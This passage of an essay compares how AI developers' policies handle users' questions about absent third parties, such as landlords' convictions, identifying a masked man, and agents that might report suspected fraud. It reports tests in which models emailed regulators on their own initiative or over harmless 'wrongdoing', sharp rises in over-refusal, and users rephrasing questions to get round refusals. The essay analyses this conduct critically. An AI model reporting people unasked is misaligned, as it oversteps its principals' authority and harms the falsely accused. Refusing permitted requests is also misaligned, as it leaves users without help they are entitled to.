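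In that version, OpenAI's list of risks includes a model "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which may then spread on social media. But the 2025 Spec doesn't seem to have a separate rule on defamation, so the absent person is protected by rules about other things.

The strongest of these is about privacy. OpenAI's models must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For example, they may give a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. They should also cite sources for personal data when possible. Whether something counts as private depends partly on context. It is unclear whether the landlord's conviction does, because courts usually announce convictions in public, but few facts could do a private person more damage.

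Under OpenAI's rule, models should also express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does, and more clearly when a mistake would have serious consequences. However, OpenAI describes these as "potential consequences to the user", such as embarrassment, financial loss or physical harm. A more general sentence about high-stakes situations could cover other people, but the rule never mentions them. If a chatbot invents a conviction for the landlord, the tenant may lose only a flat she would have liked, while he could lose his reputation.

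The Spec also ranks rules by how easily someone can override them. The privacy rule is at the top level, "root", which no user can override. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the lowest level, which a user can override without meaning to. A rule against misleading people is one level higher, but a user can override it with an explicit instruction. A tenant who types "No caveats, just yes or no" therefore can't get her landlord's private phone number, but she may well get an unhedged answer about whether he is a criminal. OpenAI could close this gap by adding a root-level rule against stating unsupported accusations about real people as fact.

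The factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. When a user complains about a coworker who types slowly, the model should sympathise without mocking the coworker. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Asking what an accountant went to prison for, for example, assumes that the accountant went to prison. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

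Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules for particular requests. Claude should hold a higher standard of honesty than many people do, avoiding even white lies, and should convey how confident it is. It should also weigh people's privacy and possible harm to those outside the conversation. The constitution compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who would not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. When Claude helps a journalist, it should check facts as a good journalist would. These principles clearly cover an absent landlord, but the constitution has no section on defamation and leaves Claude to work out what to tell the tenant.

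In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app said that factual errors should not cause serious harm to someone's health, safety or finances. That list did not include reputation, though a false accusation can lead to someone losing their job. The guidelines also ruled out malicious attacks on individuals, but a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction doesn't look like an attack when it is stated in a neutral tone.

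### Four requests

The table compares what each policy would do with four common requests.

| Request | Decline | Use the user's facts | Give a probability | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you write this essay? | Avoids a false claim but gives the teacher no next step | The essay alone doesn't show who wrote it | Useful if tests show how well the model spots AI writing | May find copied passages |
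| Is this the man in the video? | Protects strangers and lookalikes | Can compare visible details, such as a tattoo | Misleading if the face is covered | May find a published identification |
| Is my ex lying? | Leaves the user without help | Can point out contradictions | Has no sound basis | Seldom finds anything relevant |
| Has my landlord been convicted? | Withholds what may be a public record | The user doesn't have the fact | Has no sound basis | May find a court record or news report |

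A good answer to "Did you write this essay?" treats this chatbot's involvement and AI use in general as separate questions.

> I can't tell you whether I wrote this, because I have no record of what I've written for other people. I can look at whether the style resembles AI writing, but I could be wrong, and a resemblance wouldn't show whether your student broke your rules. Drafts or the document's version history would be better evidence. You could also ask the student to talk you through the argument, and I can suggest questions.

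A model that has done very well in tests of recognising AI writing could give its measured error rate and the kind of writing tested. It shouldn't claim that nobody can recognise AI writing, since that is no longer true. It should suggest questions that a nervous student who did the work could still answer, such as why they chose a particular example.

For "Is this the man in the video?", suppose the user has uploaded a clip of a masked attacker and a neighbour's profile picture.

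> I can't tell if this is your neighbour, because the mask covers most of the man's face and what's visible would fit many men. An image tool that removes the mask would only make up the missing part. Clearer footage or a record of where your neighbour was at the time could settle it. If you think you recognise him, you could give the police the original video and tell them why. I'd ask you not to post his name.

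OpenAI's 2025 rules describe a similar case in which a user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. The model should admit that it can't read the label and ask for the name rather than guess that the pills are ibuprofen. With a masked face, the user can't easily supply the missing information, so the assistant has more reason to explain where the user might find it.

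A visible difference can be more informative than a resemblance. If the attacker has a large tattoo on his hand and the neighbour has none, the neighbour is probably not the attacker, unless the tattoo is fake. If neither has a tattoo, that rules out few other people. An assistant could therefore look for details that rule the neighbour out without suggesting that a match would identify him.

Suppose a user asks, "Is my ex lying?" and pastes in a message from her former husband saying that he sent the child support on Friday and that the bank must be slow.

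> The message doesn't show whether he paid. Some transfers take a few days, but someone who hadn't paid could write the same thing. You could ask him for the payment confirmation, which should show the date and amount. If the money hasn't arrived by Wednesday, you can contact the agency that handles your payments, and you won't have to prove that he lied. If you're worried about how he'd react, you can go to the agency first.

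The user doesn't need a verdict on his honesty to get the money. The last sentence matters because a request for proof could provoke a violent man. In OpenAI's example of someone who asks whether to leave a boyfriend, the model should help them think about what has changed and leave the decision to them. That approach would be too vague here because the user needs to establish a fact, and the bank has a record of it.

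If a user asks "Has my landlord been convicted?", the assistant should search, but a name alone may not be enough to identify the landlord. The search may also find only one relevant news report.

> I found a 2019 report that a man with your landlord's name was charged with fraud, but I don't know how the case ended or whether he is the same man. The court may be able to tell you the outcome, and a date of birth would help establish whether he is your landlord. Many convictions never appear online, so finding nothing else wouldn't mean he has none. Before paying a deposit, I'd check that he owns the flat and ask who will hold the money.

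The assistant could reasonably wait to mention the report, because a tenant who reads the word "fraud" may drop the flat without checking, and an innocent man would never learn why. If the name is common, the assistant should first ask for the man's approximate age or town, and mention the charge only if those details fit. If the tenant has to pay that afternoon, the assistant would do better to mention the report with a clear warning. The checks on ownership and the deposit would protect her in either case, and also against a fraudster who has no record.

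### Do careful answers fail people in danger?

A woman who is afraid of her landlord may not have time to look for a court file, and she could be left without help if the assistant refuses to judge him. But she can often protect herself without knowing whether he is guilty. A simple formula can be used to work out how sure she needs to be before taking each step.

Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true. Let *H* be the harm that an action does if the person is innocent, and *L* the harm that it prevents if they are guilty. The expected benefit of acting is then *p* × *L*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Acting does more good than harm on average when

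*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

The scores below are invented.

| Action | Harm if he is innocent | Harm prevented if he is guilty | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a friend to the viewing | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Rent a different flat | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Post online that he is a criminal | 95 | 5 | 95% |

An assistant can therefore help with easy precautions even when it has almost no idea whether the accusation is true. OpenAI's rules already take this approach in an emergency. In one example, a user reports that someone is hanging around outside their home at night and won't leave. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services, without first asking for proof that the person is dangerous.

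A frightened or angry user may score *H* too low in the formula when someone else suffers the harm. The assistant can correct for this by mentioning what a false accusation would do to that person, which is more useful than a general reminder to be fair.

Journalists often investigate claims that no court has tested, about people who would prefer to remain private. An assistant that refused to discuss named people couldn't help a reporter investigating a landlord with 40 dangerous flats. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's models may analyse sensitive material that the user supplies, so the reporter could paste in inspection reports and ask for a timeline. This exception seems reasonable, but it also helps a jealous man who has copied his former girlfriend's messages. The model usually can't tell how either user got the material.

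### Hedges that mean something

A cautious assistant may attach a warning to everything it writes about people, and users will learn to skip it. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. If it attaches a warning to all 100, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have expected without the warning. If it attaches warnings to only 20, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, then 40% of the answers with warnings are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest (2 of 80). A warning then gives the user a reason to check the answer.

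A specific doubt is better than a general one such as "I may make mistakes." If the assistant says "I can't tell whether these two men are the same person," the user knows what to check. A specific doubt can also help the accused person, because anyone who forwards the answer with it passes on the main reason to be careful.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model at the time, had reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Having fewer caveats could help absent people if the remaining ones stand out, but it would harm them if the update also removed warnings that a claim might be about someone else with the same name. The release notes don't include figures that would show whether the update helped or harmed them.

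OpenAI's 2025 rules rank answers in order of preference: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. For accusations, the gaps between the last three matter most. A hedged but false claim that someone abused a child can still end their career, so it is much worse than no answer, while a hedged wrong guess about Paraguay's population is barely worse than none. The ranking doesn't show how much larger the first gap is, so a developer who trains a model on it would have to add that information.

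### Can a user just rephrase the question?

If an assistant won't judge a user's landlord, the user can ask for a story in which the landlord is a convicted fraudster, or add "hypothetically" to the question. OpenAI accepts that no rule can prevent this completely. For example, its models should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting, but they may describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and OpenAI treats that as misuse by the person, not as a fault in the model.

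Rephrasing a question to get around a refusal is a smaller problem for unfounded accusations than for dangerous instructions. A clever question about explosives might extract real knowledge from a model, but if the model has no information about a user's landlord, every version of the question will produce fiction at best. The main danger is that the user, or someone they send it to, believes the fiction. An assistant can reduce that danger by refusing to write realistic crime stories about named private people, or by changing the name.

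Rephrasing is a more serious threat when the information is real but private. A user who is refused a woman's home address may ask which school is nearest to her house, so the privacy rule has to cover that question too.

Many people who have acted on chatbots' false claims were not trying to get around a rule. The Texas professor asked ChatGPT a direct question and believed the answer. A policy of answering sincere users honestly would prevent many such cases, even if determined users can get around it.

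### When the assistant can act on its suspicion

Some assistants can now send emails, search files and use other programs, so they could report a suspected wrongdoer themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that are always on and work across the apps a user has connected, with a separate check before they act. While looking for a flight confirmation, an agent like this might come across a message that looks like evidence of fraud.

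In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI forbade its models to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. They may advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague on their own initiative. In the example of the person outside the house, a model that contacts the police itself is "overstepping". However, OpenAI itself monitors conversations automatically and, after a human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

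Anthropic takes a similar but less absolute position in its constitution. It accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out unless someone with authority has approved it. Its reasons include doubts about Claude's judgment, the serious harm mistakes could do, and society's lack of arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise its concerns with the people it is working for, or refuse to continue.

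The case for letting models report wrongdoing is strongest when the user is the wrongdoer. If a manager is hiding deaths in a company's drug trial, raising concerns with that manager may achieve nothing, and patients could die. But an agent often sees only some of the evidence. A payment that looks like a bribe in one email may be a refund, and the explanation may be in a phone call that nobody recorded. Someone could also plant a forged document for the agent to find.

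The number of false reports could be very large. Suppose agents read the files of a million businesses, of which one in 1,000 is committing serious fraud. If they catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of the honest businesses, they will send 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of the reports will accuse innocent people. Investigators could treat the reports as leads, but they would need time to read nearly 11,000 of them.

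Tests from 2025 suggest that this worry was justified for the models of that time, though newer ones may behave differently. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when testers gave it the tools and told it to act boldly. Later that year, Anthropic researchers built scenarios in which a company's supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Some models still tried to report it. They seem to have reacted more to the secret memos and worried employees in the story than to any actual harm.

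A ban on whistleblowing doesn't protect everyone an agent might accuse. If an employer tells an agent to check expense claims, reporting a suspicious claim is the agent's job. The employee isn't in the conversation and may first hear of the suspicion at a disciplinary meeting. The agent should attach the receipts, explain exactly what doesn't match, and list innocent explanations the employer could check, such as a hotel charging the card twice.

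An agent may also send an accusation because the user asked it to. OpenAI's 2025 rules treat emails as side effects that can be hard to undo. Under these rules, the model should show the user what it will send and to whom before taking a sensitive or irreversible step that goes beyond the request. The user could then catch a wrong address or an angry draft, but the accused person would have no chance to object. If the allegation is serious, the agent could also point out which statements in the email lack evidence.

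### Do models behave as their developers intend?

Published rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the October version, notes that OpenAI still says its working models do not fully reflect the Spec.

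In the test closest to the landlord question, the Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 tried to get their models to produce invented lawsuits and partly correct biographies. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the results differed between languages.

The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit in English, German, French and Italian, but did so less reliably in Serbian, which the testers chose as a low-resource language, meaning one with relatively little training text. The report doesn't give the number of prompts or failures, so the size of the difference is unknown. In Serbian, the models also did worse on health questions that assumed something harmful was true, and refused fewer requests about weapons, so the weakness seems to be general. A person's protection from a false accusation may therefore depend on the language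 someone else uses to ask about them, and testing chatbots only in English will miss this.

The developers released the models anyway because they considered them better in this respect than other common open models. The report gives no figures for that comparison either.

Some of the caution may come from a general tendency to refuse. Xu and colleagues also measured refusals on a set of difficult requests, some of which a model should refuse and many of which it should answer. The smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of them at an early stage of post-training and 81.5% by the end. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Only the trend is meaningful, since some refusals were correct. A model that refuses this often would do well on a test that counts only false accusations, even if it also refused to tell a tenant about a well-documented conviction.

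Models may also have trouble with detailed rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models written policies and conversations between users and chatbots, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies were rewritten using unfamiliar, fictional concepts.

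The scoring behind those figures is strict, because missing one broken rule counts as a complete failure, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The test also measures how well a model monitors someone else's conversation, not how well it follows rules in its own. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% still matters for writing a policy on accusations. "Don't discuss private people's convictions" is a simple rule, and adding exceptions for tenants, victims and reporters makes it fairer but probably harder for a model to apply.

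None of these tests compares the four policies or measures what users do after reading the answers. In a useful test, testers would ask an assistant the same questions about people with verified convictions, people with clean records, namesakes of criminals, and people who don't exist. They would count both the true convictions the assistant withheld and the false ones it reported, and repeat the questions in several languages. They could then show the answers to volunteers and ask whether they would still rent the flat.
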